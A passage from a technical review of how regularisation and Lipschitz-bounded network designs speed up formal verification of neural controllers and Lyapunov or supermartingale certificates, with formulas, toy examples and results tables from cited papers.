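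They combined this loss with three simpler measures. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, drives many weights towards zero. Pruning then deletes weights smaller than 0.001 in magnitude. ReLU pruning replaces a unit with zero if it is active on fewer than 10 per cent of the training images, and with a linear unit if it is inactive on fewer than 10 per cent. The table shows results for digits with ε = 0.1, and each row adds one measure to those above it.

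| Training | Undecided ReLUs | Solving time | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19% |
| + L1 penalty | 505 | 22 s | 82% |
| + pruning of small weights | 503 | 12 s | 89% |
| + ReLU pruning | 278 | 6.4 s | 92% |
| + stability loss | 101 | 0.49 s | 94% |

The solver had an hour per image for the first row, which covers only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the other rows. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 99.2 to 98.7 per cent over the whole sequence.

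The L1 penalty gave the largest speedup, but it also removed two-thirds of the undecided units, so the effect of sparser weights is hard to separate from that of fewer undecided units. Pruning small weights separates the two better, since it left the number of undecided units almost unchanged. It still halved the solving time, because the solver had fewer terms to handle.

The stability loss made solving 4 to 13 times faster on digits and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These factors exclude the time spent computing bounds and setting up the MILP. For the digits in the table, setup took 9.6 seconds without the stability loss and 5.0 with it. The total fell from 16 seconds to 5.5, a factor of 3 instead of 13. With setup included, the speedup was 2.4 to 3 times across all the digit experiments and 1.3 to 2.6 times on the photographs.

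The loss of accuracy was greater on photographs. With the larger of two values of ε, accuracy fell from 51 to 40 per cent, though the share of images with a proof rose from 7 to 20 per cent. That network had only 54 undecided units on average but took 22 seconds per image to solve, while the final digit network had 101 and took half a second. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some problems stay slow despite having few 0–1 variables, and they could not identify why.

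### Does the idea carry over to Lyapunov functions?

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have trained a controller and a Lyapunov function with a ReLU-stability loss and then timed an MILP solver. The closest work in control is on barrier functions, which are zero on the edge of a safe region and prove that trajectories never cross it. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) observe that verification slows down as more of the network's linear pieces meet that edge. During training, they cluster sampled states near the edge and penalise differences in the units' on–off patterns between states in the same cluster. They replace the on–off switch with a steep sigmoid because the switch has no useful gradient.

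Zhang and colleagues report significantly faster verification, but they combined the penalty with a new verification algorithm that enumerates pieces instead of solving one large MILP. Their task is also easier in one respect, because the condition on the motion has to hold only along the edge of the safe region, whereas a Lyapunov function must decrease throughout the certified region.

The size of the region is the main obstacle to copying the image method. An image classifier is verified over a separate small neighbourhood for each image, so a ReLU can be on around one image and off around another. A controller must be verified over one large box. If no ReLU were undecided anywhere in that box, both networks would reduce to linear functions plus constants. This might be acceptable for the controller, since linear controllers with clamping often work. But it would rule out a V made only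 of ReLUs, because V is zero at the equilibrium, and a linear function that rises from zero in one direction becomes negative in the opposite direction.

A stability loss for Lyapunov functions would therefore have to work on small cells. The formula gives another reason for this, because its tanh is almost flat on wide ranges. A unit with bounds of −3 and 3 gets a gradient more than a million times weaker than a unit with bounds of −2 and 0.5. On the pendulum's box, a unit whose input is the angular speed has bounds of −12 and 12, and its gradient is zero to machine precision. The loss would have almost no effect on the units that most need settling, unless training drew small cells from the box and computed the bounds on each.

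On small cells, settling one unit of V can remove two variables, but only if the unit is settled at both x and x', and the range of x' is wider. In Wu and colleagues' pendulum, the strongest torque changes the angular speed by 8 radians per second in one time step. If the interval bounds allow full torque in either direction, the range of the next speed is 16 radians per second wider than the range of the current one, on a box that is only 24 wide. Many units of V will then be settled at x but undecided at x', however small the cell. Better bounds on the command would help more here than another penalty on V.

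Near the equilibrium, some units must stay undecided. *Hyperlyve* notes that several switching surfaces of a ReLU Lyapunov function meet there. There must be at least as many as the state has dimensions, because otherwise some straight line through the equilibrium would cross none of them, and V would be linear along it and so negative on one side. In the V of Dai and colleagues, the absolute values can supply these surfaces instead, but they also need 0–1 variables. For a six-dimensional quadrotor, this normally means 12 variables on the cell around the equilibrium, six for each of the two evaluations of V. A solver can handle 12, so this minimum matters only if a stability loss keeps penalizing the unavoidable switching and flattens V where the decrease is already smallest.

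Encouraging sparse weights looks like the safer measure to adopt. In the six-dimensional example with 4,096 cells, the unit that used all six state variables was undecided on 63 per cent of the cells. A unit that gives equal weight to only two of them is undecided on 25 per cent. Sparsity thus leaves fewer units undecided without any loss term that targets them, as it seems to have done for the digits, and the gradient of a sparsity penalty does not vanish on a large box. Yang and colleagues already train with an L1 penalty, though they verify by bound propagation and chose the penalty to reduce the networks' Lipschitz constants.

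ReLU pruning needs more care, because a controller unit that is active in only 5 per cent of the box may be needed to recover the machine from an extreme tilt. Deleting it cannot produce a false proof, since the verifier checks the pruned network, but it can create violations or shrink the certified region. If pruning came before the last rounds of counterexample-guided training, those rounds could adjust the remaining units to compensate.

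## How does a smaller Lipschitz constant shorten a proof by sampling?

The running time of a verifier that works by sampling depends mainly on the number of grid points it needs. A smaller Lipschitz constant or a larger decrease in V reduces that number, and training can influence both. Undecided ReLUs do not slow it down, because it does not have to consider the network's linear pieces separately.

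### From one point to its surroundings

Let F(x) = V(x') − V(x), which must be negative. Suppose V falls by a margin m at a grid point, so that F = −m there, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of F. At a distance r from the grid point, F can have risen by at most Lr, so

F(x) ≤ −m + Lr

If the Lyapunov function V falls by m at a grid point, and the change in V has Lipschitz constant L, then V also falls at every state less than m/L away. If every state lies within a distance τ (the mesh) of some grid point, the verifier only has to check that V falls by more than τL at each grid point.

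Most of this work measures distance by adding up the differences in all coordinates. In d dimensions, a cubic cell with sides of length 2τ/d then stays within τ of its centre, and a box of width W needs

N = (dW / 2τ)ᵈ

cells. With τ just below m/L, that is about (dWL / 2m)ᵈ. Halving L divides the number of cells by 2ᵈ, which is 4 in two dimensions and 64 in six. Doubling the smallest margin has the same effect.

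### Assembling the constant

The verifier builds its constant from three simpler ones: L_f for the physics, L_π for the controller and L_V for the Lyapunov function. If the state moves by τ, the command changes by at most L_π τ, so state and command together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V(x') by at most L_V times that. V(x) can itself change by L_V τ in the opposite direction. The sum gives the constant

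K = L_V ( L_f (L_π + 1) + 1 )

which Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, use in place of L.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) tightens the formula in two ways. It drops the final 1, because interval arithmetic usually gives a better lower bound on V over a cell. It also splits L_f into a constant L_x for changes in the state and a constant L_u for changes in the command, which replaces L_f(L_π + 1) with L_x + L_u L_π. In one task, where a vehicle avoids two obstacles, L_x = 3, L_u = 0.2 and L_π is about 5.25, so the old expression gives 18.75 and the new one 4.05. In two dimensions, that difference alone reduces the number of grid points by a factor of about 21.

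Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is intractable, so verifiers use an upper bound. The standard bound is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights leaving any one of its inputs. This bound is valid because a ReLU never increases distances, but it assumes that the worst cases of all layers coincide.

Badings and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of two inputs, two ReLUs and one output. The first input connects to the ReLUs with weights 4 and −1, and the second with weights −1 and 1. The output weights are 1 and 2. The layer norms are 5 and 2, so their product is 10. This product multiplies the weight of 4 by 2, although that weight leads to the ReLU with output weight 1. Using each ReLU's own output weight gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6.

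Their second refinement writes ReLU(y) as y/2 + |y|/2. For the linear half, the program can multiply the weight matrices before taking a norm, so weights of opposite sign cancel. The linear half alone gives 2, and averaging this with 6 gives 4, the exact constant of this network. For networks of realistic size, the calculation takes 0.2 milliseconds once the code is compiled. LipBaB, a branch-and-bound program for the same task, usually took more than 100 seconds to find a better bound.

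The toy system x' = x + 0.1u shows how much improvement is still possible. The controller with two cancelling neurons and k = 40 outputs −x on positive states. With this controller and V(x) = |x|, K = 1 + 0.1L_π + 1.

| Bound on the controller's constant | L_π | K | Cells from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 82 | 10.2 | 118 |
| Tracking output weights | 81 | 10.1 | 117 |
| Tracking output weights and splitting the ReLU | 41 | 6.1 | 71 |
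| Exact | 1 | 2.1 | 25 |

The better bounds help, but they don't remove the problem caused by large cancelling weights. Even with the exact constant for each part, K is far too high. F(x) is −0.1x, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.1, and a single grid point at 0.55 would cover the whole range. K is 21 times as large because computing K adds the changes in V(x') and V(x) as if they were independent, although they almost cancel.

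A verifier can recover some of this loss by bounding the condition more tightly on each cell. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* uses Taylor expansions around each cell's midpoint, with a plain Lipschitz bound for the required margin.

### Penalising steep networks

Most work on Lipschitz penalties for sampling proofs concerns machines subject to random disturbances, such as gusts of wind. A disturbance can push the state outwards, so V may rise on some steps. Lechner and colleagues therefore require V to fall on average: from every state outside a target set, its expected value after one step must be at least ε below its current value. A non-negative function with this property is called a ranking supermartingale. Its existence proves that the system, starting from x₀, reaches the target set with probability 1, after at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average.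 Lechner and colleagues assume that the system then stays there.

The proof by sampling works as before, with the expected value in place of V(x'). To bound that value from above, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells and applies interval arithmetic to each. The training loss is

(1/N) Σ max( 0, V̄(xᵢ') − V(xᵢ) + τK ) + λ · max( 0, L_V − δ / (τ(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)) )

where V̄ is the average of V over sampled next states. The first term asks for the decrease of τK that a proof with mesh τ needs. The second penalises L_V once τK exceeds δ. (The printed penalty has the difference the wrong way round, which would punish low constants and contradict the paper's own convergence theorem.) Training used a mesh of 0.1, while the verifier used 0.01 or less. The loss therefore demanded at least ten times the decrease that the final proof required, which is the kind of margin that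 leaves a verifier room for error.

Training can lower the penalty on L_V without shortening the proof, because these conditions don't fix the scale of V. Dividing V by ten shrinks the penalty, but the proof still needs the same grid.

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional linear system and a pendulum, using fixed controllers that they had already trained by reinforcement learning with a Lipschitz penalty. The linear system took 559 seconds and four rounds of training and checking, with a mesh of 0.002. The pendulum run split only the cells that failed, and took 176 seconds and two rounds with a mesh of 0.01. Without this option, it took 2,020 seconds and five rounds with a mesh of 0.002. On the linear system, the same option increased the time from 559 to 3,007 seconds. The researchers report no runs without the Lipschitz penalty.

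Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train the controller as well, and add an unsafe set that the system must avoid. V must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. A non-negative quantity that falls on average has at most a 1 − p chance of ever growing from 1 to 1/(1 − p), so the system reaches the target without entering the unsafe set with probability at least p. These two values also fix the scale of V, which closes the loophole. For the controller and for V, the loss includes a penalty of

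λ · max( 0, ∏ maxⱼ Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| − c )

The product runs over the layers and is the same product of layer norms as above, and c is the target for the constant.

Žikelić and colleagues write that a lower Lipschitz constant permits a wider mesh and so speeds up verification significantly, but they do not compare verification times with and without the penalty. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) adopts the same penalty for the same reason.

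They compared training V alone with training V and the controller together, starting from controllers that had only 20 iterations of reinforcement learning instead of the usual 100. With the controller fixed, no run produced a proof on any of three systems. Joint training proved a probability of 96.7 per cent for the linear system after four rounds and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance after three, but failed on the pendulum. This is good evidence for joint training, but not specifically that it makes proofs easier, because the barely trained controllers may have been unsafe. In that case, no proof could exist until joint training had repaired their behaviour.

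### A certificate on a logarithmic scale

No penalty can make V flatter than the specification allows. If D is the distance between the starting states and the unsafe set, V has to climb from 1 to 1/(1 − p) within that distance, so

L_V ≥ ( 1/(1 − p) − 1 ) / D

In the pendulum task of Badings and colleagues, D is 0.3, so L_V must be at least 13 for a probability of 80 per cent and at least 3.3 million for 99.9999 per cent.

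Their solution is to train the network to output the logarithm of the certificate. The new V only has to climb from 0 to log(1/(1 − p)), which is 13.8 at 99.9999 per cent, so the smallest possible constant is 46. The networks they trained for this task had a constant of at most about 120. At each grid point, the verifier checks that

log E[ exp V(x') ] < V_min − τK

where E is the average over disturbances and V_min is a lower bound on V over the cell. This is enough because V(x') can rise by at most τK within the cell, which multiplies exp V(x') by at most exp(τK) and therefore adds at most τK to the logarithm.

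The exponential of the new function satisfies the old conditions, so the certificate is mathematically the same, and the gain comes from how the verifier accounts for its steepness. The old method applies the certificate's steepest slope everywhere, while the new one in effect uses the slope at the certificate's current value. For example, with p = 0.9999, K = 20 for the logarithmic function and a mesh of 0.001, the old certificate has the value exp(5) = 148.4 at a state where V = 5. The new condition requires its expected next value to be below 145.5, while the old condition requires a value below −51.6, which is impossible because the certificate is positive. Reaching 145.5 with the old condition would take a mesh more than 60 times finer in each dimension, or over 3,600 times as many points in two dimensions.

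Badings and colleagues tested the logarithm and the tighter Lipschitz bounds separately and together, with ten runs per setting. The table gives average times in seconds for training and verification. A dash means at least three runs failed to finish within 30 minutes. The triple integrator is a linear system with three state dimensions.

| Method | Pendulum, 80% | Pendulum, 99% | Pendulum, 99.9999% | Triple integrator, 90% | Triple integrator, 99.9999% |
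|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 721 | – | – | – | – |
| Tighter bounds | 108 | – | – | 1,208 | – |
| Logarithm | 226 | 216 | 218 | 1,215 | 1,197 |
| Both | 77 | 85 | 137 | 453 | 454 |

With the logarithm, the method can prove high probabilities that it could not prove otherwise, and the time needed hardly depends on p. The tighter bounds mainly save time. On the pendulum at 80 per cent, they cut the time by a factor of almost seven without changing the form of the networks. With both improvements, the method proved 99.9999 per cent on all four two-dimensional tasks, whereas the highest probabilities that Žikelić and colleagues had proved in their main experiment were between 90 and 93 per cent.

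The controller and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, compared with eight neurons per layer in the controllers of Yang and colleagues. Sampling works for networks this large because it only requires evaluating them, so extra neurons add little work per point, although they can loosen the bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Taking the logarithm would probably help less for an ordinary Lyapunov function V. There is no unsafe set that requires V to be steep, and log V tends to minus infinity at the equilibrium, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant near that point.

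### Is the penalty still needed?

Badings and colleagues left the Lipschitz penalty out of joint training. They say it has no substantial effect when combined with their method, and that a target set too low can hamper convergence. They give no figures for either claim.

Their training may still favour low Lipschitz constants. The loss still requires a decrease that grows with K, so flatter networks satisfy it more easily. A larger mesh τ in the loss strengthens this requirement, which makes training harder but the final proof faster. They therefore start with a fairly large τ, usually 0.001 in two dimensions, and multiply it by 0.8 after each round. They also penalise the controller during the initial reinforcement learning whenever its constant exceeds 10.

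Another of their experiments comes closest to testing that initial penalty. They repeated the 99.9999 per cent proofs with controllers from four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, none of which used a Lipschitz penalty. After the same 100,000 training steps, the proofs for the linear system took 66 to 180 seconds, compared with 42 for the penalised controllers. The proofs for the pendulum took 193 to 295 seconds with three of the algorithms, compared with 137 for the penalised controllers, and failed with the fourth. These results fit the claim that flatter controllers are easier to verify. But the learning algorithm, the reward and the mesh in the loss also changed, so the penalty may explain only part of the difference.

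### Flat controllers and feedback

A smaller Lipschitz constant helps only if the margin m does not shrink with it, and weak feedback shrinks the margin. In the toy system with u = −gx and V(x) = |x|, K = 2 + 0.1g, where g is the gain. In the table, the verifier is assumed to know the controller's exact Lipschitz constant, g.

| Gain g | Decrease in V per step | K | Cells from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
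| 0.1 | 1% | 2.01 | 232 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.1 | 25 |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 4 |
| 19 | 10% | 3.9 | 45 |

Reducing the gain from 1 to 0.1 lowers K by only 4 per cent but removes nine-tenths of the margin, so the proof becomes nine times as long. A fairly steep controller has the shortest proof. K and the margin both get worse only at gains above 10, where the state overshoots the equilibrium.

The balance depends on how strongly the command acts on the state. In the toy system, L_u is 0.1, so the controller hardly affects K. In the pendulum of Badings and colleagues, L_u is 8.4 and L_x is about 1.8, so raising L_π from 0.5 to 1 increases L_x + L_u L_π from 6.0 to 10.2. The two-dimensional grid then needs almost three times as many points unless the margin also grows.

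Motor limits make high gain less attractive. Suppose the toy system's command cannot exceed 1 in either direction. With g = 10, the motor is at its limit for every state beyond 0.1, where V falls by only 0.1 per step. The proof takes 14 cells instead of 4, because K still accounts for the controller's steep slope near the equilibrium. A verifier that computed a separate constant for each part of the region would use a controller slope of 0 beyond 0.1 and need about nine cells.

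For an unstable system, setting the penalty's target for the controller's Lipschitz constant too low can make a proof impossible. For example, x' = 1.1x + 0.1u needs a gain above 1, so no controller can meet both a target below 1 and the decrease condition. Training then produces a compromise that depends on λ. A safer target is somewhat above the constant of a controller already known to stabilise the system, such as an LQR. The part of the constant worth removing comes from weights that cancel each other, because it contributes nothing to the feedback. Designers can also reduce it with an L1 penalty on the weights or with layers that limit the slope by construction.

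### Growth with dimension

The number of cells grows rapidly with dimension, even when the Lipschitz constant K is small. For a box of width 2 and a mesh of 0.01, the formula gives 40,000 cells in two dimensions, 27 million in three, 26 billion in four and 47 quadrillion in six. K would have to fall by a factor of 16 to reduce the six-dimensional grid to 2.7 billion cells, the number of boxes that α,β-CROWN processed for Shi and colleagues' quadrotor controller. With random disturbances, each cell also requires many evaluations of V. Badings and colleagues divide the disturbances into 144 cells for most of their two-dimensional tasks.

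To avoid a uniformly fine grid, the method starts with a coarse one, whose mesh is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.04 in three and 0.06 in four. If a cell fails, the method checks whether the grid point itself violates the condition. If so, a finer grid cannot help, and the point goes back to training as a counterexample. Otherwise the method splits the cell, by an amount that depends on how badly it failed. In four dimensions, the method proved probabilities of up to 99.99 per cent for a simulated drone within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs.

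*Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes an initial grid whose cells grow with their distance from the equilibrium. The grid leaves out a small cube around the equilibrium. The first layer surrounds this cube with cubes of the same size, and each later layer uses cubes three times as wide as those in the layer before. Each layer has 3ᵈ − 1 cubes in d dimensions, or 728 in six. Seven layers use about 5,100 cubes and reach more than a thousand times as far as the central cube. A uniform grid of the smallest cubes would need about 10¹⁸ to reach a thousand times as far.

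The layered grid suits Lyapunov functions because the margin, like the cube size, often grows with distance from the equilibrium. In the toy system with a gain of 1, a grid point covers a radius of about 5 per cent of its distance from the equilibrium. The cubes have a half-width of 50 per cent of that distance, so the verifier would have to split each cube into about ten parts along every axis. If a six-dimensional system behaved the same way, the total would be roughly five billion cells. The total still grows exponentially with the dimension, but the size of the smallest cube now affects it only through the number of layers.

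### Constants that enter by assumption

A proof by sampling is sound only if the Lipschitz constant it uses is at least the true value. If a verifier uses half the true value L, it accepts grid points where V falls by just over τL/2. F can rise by up to τL between such a point and the edge of its cell, so V may increase there even though the check passes.

Both Lechner and colleagues and Žikelić and colleagues assume that the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is known. This is a small gap for a simulated system, because anyone with the equations can bound their derivatives, and Badings and colleagues list L_x and L_u for every task. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) also derives the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics from an analytic model, and it computes the constant of V with a method that guarantees an upper bound.

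The gap is wider when a learned model replaces the equations. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected* (2025) bounds the model's error at any state by the error measured at the nearest grid point, plus the distance to that point times the sum of two Lipschitz constants, one for the model and one for the true system. The theorem assumes both constants are known. A designer can compute a bound for the model's constant, but cannot get one for the true system's from any finite set of measurements, because the system might change abruptly between two of them.

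*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis of Flexible* (2026), on power supplies for electric railways, checks a mesh of states with an estimated Lipschitz constant, L_V(1 + L_f). If such an estimate comes from slopes between sampled states, it can be too low but never too high. The formula also fits continuous time poorly, because it bounds changes in V(x') − V(x), whereas the slope of V along the motion, ∇V(x) · f(x), also depends on how quickly the gradient of V changes. For example, if f(x) = 1 and V(x) = sin(10x)/10, the formula gives a constant of 1, but the slope is cos(10x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 10.

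## Do weight penalties and Lipschitz-bounded networks help other verifiers?

A proof by sampling uses the Lipschitz constant directly, so a smaller constant means fewer grid points. Bound propagation works from the network's weights instead of a Lipschitz constant. Yang and colleagues nevertheless penalised large weights when training networks that they then verified with α,β-CROWN. A more recent approach uses networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound and a verifier designed to exploit it.

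### A penalty on every weight

The full training loss of Yang and colleagues is

Σ L(xᵢ) + c₁·L_roa + c₂·‖θ‖₁ + c₃·L_obs

L is the violation at a counterexample, L_roa pulls the candidate states into the sublevel set, and L_obs trains the state estimator used under output feedback. The remaining term is an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of all the trained parameters: the weights and biases of the controller, V and the state estimator, and the matrix R in the formula for V. Yang and colleagues included it to make verification easier by indirectly lowering the networks' Lipschitz constants.

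A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs shows why smaller weights should help bound propagation. Take a cell that extends a distance h from its centre along every axis. If unit j has incoming weights wᵢⱼ, its input varies over a range of at most 2h Σᵢ|wᵢⱼ|. When the unit is undecided, the verifier encloses it between two lines, and with the best choice of lines the error is at most a quarter of that range. The outgoing weight vⱼ then multiplies the error. Over all the units, the bound on the network's output is therefore off by at most

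(h/2) Σⱼ |vⱼ| Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|

Halving every weight in both layers reduces this limit to a quarter. In deeper networks, errors in one layer also widen the input ranges of the next, so the effect of large weights compounds. But halving the weights also weakens the controller's feedback, so the proof gets shorter only if the removed parts of the weights were mostly cancelling one another.

An L1 penalty does favour removing such weights. A ReLU network computes the same function if a unit's incoming weights double and its outgoing weight halves, so training can lower the penalty by rescaling weights without changing the function. For a unit with |vⱼ| Σᵢ|wᵢⱼ| = p, the lowest possible penalty is 2√p. In the toy controller with two cancelling neurons, rescaling could lower the penalty for k = 40 from 83 to about 25, but the penalty for k = 0 is only 2. Because of the square root, several moderate units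 also have a higher penalty than one large unit with the same total p, so the penalty tends to switch units off altogether. The same reasoning applies to the leaky ReLUs that Yang and colleagues use, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

Training can more easily lower the penalty on V without shortening the proof, because it can shrink V and its threshold ρ together. Only the fixed number ε in the formula for V limits this shrinking.

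How much the penalty helped is unknown. Yang and colleagues credit their success to counterexamples that take little compute to find, combined with well-chosen regularisation, but their paper, its appendix and the instructions published with their code do not compare runs with and without the penalty. The large speedup Xiao and colleagues measured with an L1 penalty does not settle the question, because their verifier was a MILP solver and their networks were image classifiers, which have no feedback control for the penalty to weaken.

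### Layers that cannot be steep

A penalty encourages a small Lipschitz constant but doesn't guarantee one. Alternatively, each layer can be built so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a limit, whatever its weights are. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such layers, which researchers developed mainly to make networks robust to disturbed inputs. With a known limit, a single evaluation of the network is enough to calculate how large a disturbance its answer can withstand.

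Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami use these layers for both the controller and V in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They consider three constructions, all of which prevent a layer from increasing the distance between two inputs:

- Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.
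- Orthogonal layers use matrices whose stretching factors all equal 1.
- Sandwich layers place one matrix before the activation function and another after it. In the version used for V, each matrix can lengthen a vector by up to √2, but a constraint that links the two keeps the whole layer from doing so. Multiplying the two norms would give a limit of 2 instead of 1.

The network multiplies the state by √γ before the first layer and the last layer's output by √γ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most γ. Subtracting the network's output at the equilibrium makes V zero there without changing this bound, and clipping the controller's output to the motor limits cannot raise it.

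A limit on slope also gives a limit on curvature if the activation functions are smooth. V therefore uses tanh units, whose second derivative never exceeds 0.77. In an ordinary network, the surrounding layers can amplify each unit's bend. Here they cannot, so the contributions of the layers simply add up. With n hidden layers and either spectral normalisation or orthogonal layers, the spectral norm of V's matrix of second derivatives is at most

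0.77 n γ^(3/2)

The corresponding limit on the third derivatives is γ²(0.89 n(n − 1) + 2n). For γ = 1, the limits on the second and third derivatives are 0.77 and 2 with one hidden layer, and 2.3 and 11.3 with three. For the sandwich layers used in V, the limits are 2.8 times as high for the second derivatives and 4 to 8 times as high for the third. Wei and colleagues also computed curvature limits for ordinary networks and found that these grew much faster with depth, but the comparison used random weights, not trained ones.

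### Using curvature in the proof

The verifier must show that some quantity Φ is never negative on a cell. Φ might be V itself or the rate at which V falls. In one dimension, with midpoint m and half-width v, it computes three lower bounds:

Φ(m) − Kv

Φ(m) − |Φ'(m)|v − ½Hv²

Φ(m) − |Φ'(m)|v − ½|Φ''(m)|v² − ⅙Tv³

K, H and T are limits on the first, second and third derivatives. The verifier keeps the highest of the three bounds and splits the cell in two if that bound is negative. Proofs by sampling use the formula with K. The other two formulas are Taylor expansions, which use the actual slope at the midpoint and apply the worst-case limits only to a remainder that shrinks quickly as the cell gets smaller.

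The toy system x' = 0.9x with V(x) = x² shows the gain. V falls by 0.19x² per step, and K and H are both 0.38 on the states from 0 to 1. For a cell centred at m, the bound with H permits a half-width of 0.41m. The bound with K permits only m²/2, because it uses the same rate of change in the decrease near the equilibrium as at x = 1. Covering the states from 0.1 to 1 takes 9 cells with K and 3 with H, and covering those from 0.01 to 1 takes about 99 with K and 6 with H.

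In d dimensions, with a tolerance δ for violations, the worst-case number of cells grows like (K/δ)ᵈ if the verifier uses only the slope bound K, and like (H/δ)^(d/2) if it uses the curvature bound H. In six dimensions, halving K divides the worst case by 64, while halving H divides it by 8. The verifier that uses curvature needs far fewer cells, but improving the network reduces that number by a smaller factor.

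The controller's ReLUs and the motor limits create kinks in the decrease condition where a Taylor expansion does not work, so the verifier expands V and the physics separately. For the controller, it uses only the Lipschitz limit γ_π, which bounds how much the command can change per unit of distance from the cell's midpoint. This part of the error is proportional to the cell's width, as it would be with sampling, so a steep controller still takes a lot of computation to verify.

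### How much of the speed comes from the network?

Wei and colleagues tested six continuous-time systems, including a third-order system from the control literature and a four-joint SCARA robot arm. The Lyapunov function V must decrease despite disturbances such as friction or wind. A persistent disturbance can prevent this near the equilibrium, so the check excludes a ball around it of radius 0.05 to 0.5. The proof therefore shows that the state ends up near the equilibrium, not that it converges to it.

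The table gives the average time to check the decrease condition for a V with one hidden layer of 128 units, over four random seeds. The α,β-CROWN entries marked "error" are numerical or software failures, so they don't measure its speed.

| System | State dimensions | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Taylor bounds, processor | Taylor bounds, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 989 s (2 of 4 runs) | 4.4 s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
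| Path following | 2 | 3.8 s | error | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | about 107 s (1 of 4 runs) | error | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 h | error | 89 s | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | error | 1.9 h | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | error | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

All the programs checked the same networks, so the advantage over dReal comes from the verifier. On the pendulum, it is more than 1,000 times faster than dReal even without a graphics card. Speedups this large are also possible without Lipschitz limits. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports that an extended α,β-CROWN, which does not use them, is 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal.

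On the pendulum, dReal took 0.06 seconds to prove that V is positive when V had one hidden layer, and more than an hour when it had three. The new verifier took about 0.3 seconds in both cases.

Wei and colleagues ran their verifier with the slope limit alone to see what the curvature limits add. The pendulum's decrease check took 0.17 seconds instead of 0.71, because each cell needed less computation. On cart-pole, however, the check did not finish within four hours, compared with 13 seconds for the full method, and on the robot arm it did not finish within twelve hours. A small Lipschitz constant therefore does little for this verifier in four or more dimensions unless it also limits curvature.

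The special layers may not account for that whole difference. An ordinary tanh network also has curvature limits, though larger ones, and the same verifier could use them. The comparison doesn't include proof times for such a network trained on the same task, so we can't separate the effect of the layers from that of the Taylor bounds.

The three constructions can be compared more directly, because the verifier stays the same. For cart-pole with three hidden layers in V, the decrease check took 41 seconds with spectral normalisation, 59 with orthogonal layers and 78 with sandwich layers. This order is consistent with the looser curvature limits of sandwich layers. The average certified regions were almost equal, at 5.3 to 5.4 per cent of the box. Sandwich layers were the best choice on the pendulum, where they certified 74 per cent of the box, against about 60 per cent for the other two,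 and every check took around a second or less.

Wei and colleagues certified larger regions than their baselines despite the limits. With one hidden layer in V, the region covered 72 per cent of the pendulum's box, compared with 23 per cent for an LQR and 29 per cent for Chang and colleagues' method. On cart-pole it covered 5.4 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent for the LQR. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the limits make networks less expressive, but comparisons with an LQR and an older training method don't show how much the limits shrink the region.

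The quadrotor result also shows that a neural V can be verified in six dimensions, where Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues used a quadratic V. The 8.4 minutes are not comparable with Yang and colleagues' 1.1 hours for their quadrotor, because Wei and colleagues' box has about 1,900 times less volume, with tilts of up to 17 degrees instead of 90, and their system runs in continuous time with different physical parameters.

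### Why V can be rescaled and a controller cannot

Limiting how steep V can be excludes no Lyapunov function in principle, because scaling down a V that is too steep, along with its threshold, does not change what it certifies.

The capped network may not be able to represent the scaled-down V, because the permittedslope is proportional to γ but the permitted curvature is proportional to γ^(3/2). Reducing the cap to a quarter reduces the slope to a quarter and the curvature to an eighth, so V must bend less relative to its slope. This may help the verifier, but it also rules out some shapes unless the designer adds layers.

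Lowering the cap from 4 to 1 cut the cart-pole check from 18 seconds to 11, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the quadrotor check from 506 seconds to 293. Some of this speedup may come from a less precise check. The verifier tolerates violations of up to one millionth whatever the scale of V, so, as Wei and colleagues warn, shrinking V lowers the relative precision. A very low cap also makes training harder, because it flattens V so much that its gradients almost vanish. Wei and colleagues do not report how the certified region changed with the cap.

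A controller's output cannot be rescaled in the same way, because it is a physical command. Halving the torque changes the motion, and an unstable machine may need a certain gain to be stabilised. Changing the units does not help, because the verifier's error depends on the product of the network's Lipschitz constant and the machine's response to one unit of torque. If the units are 38 times larger, the Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of 38, but the response per unit rises by the same factor.

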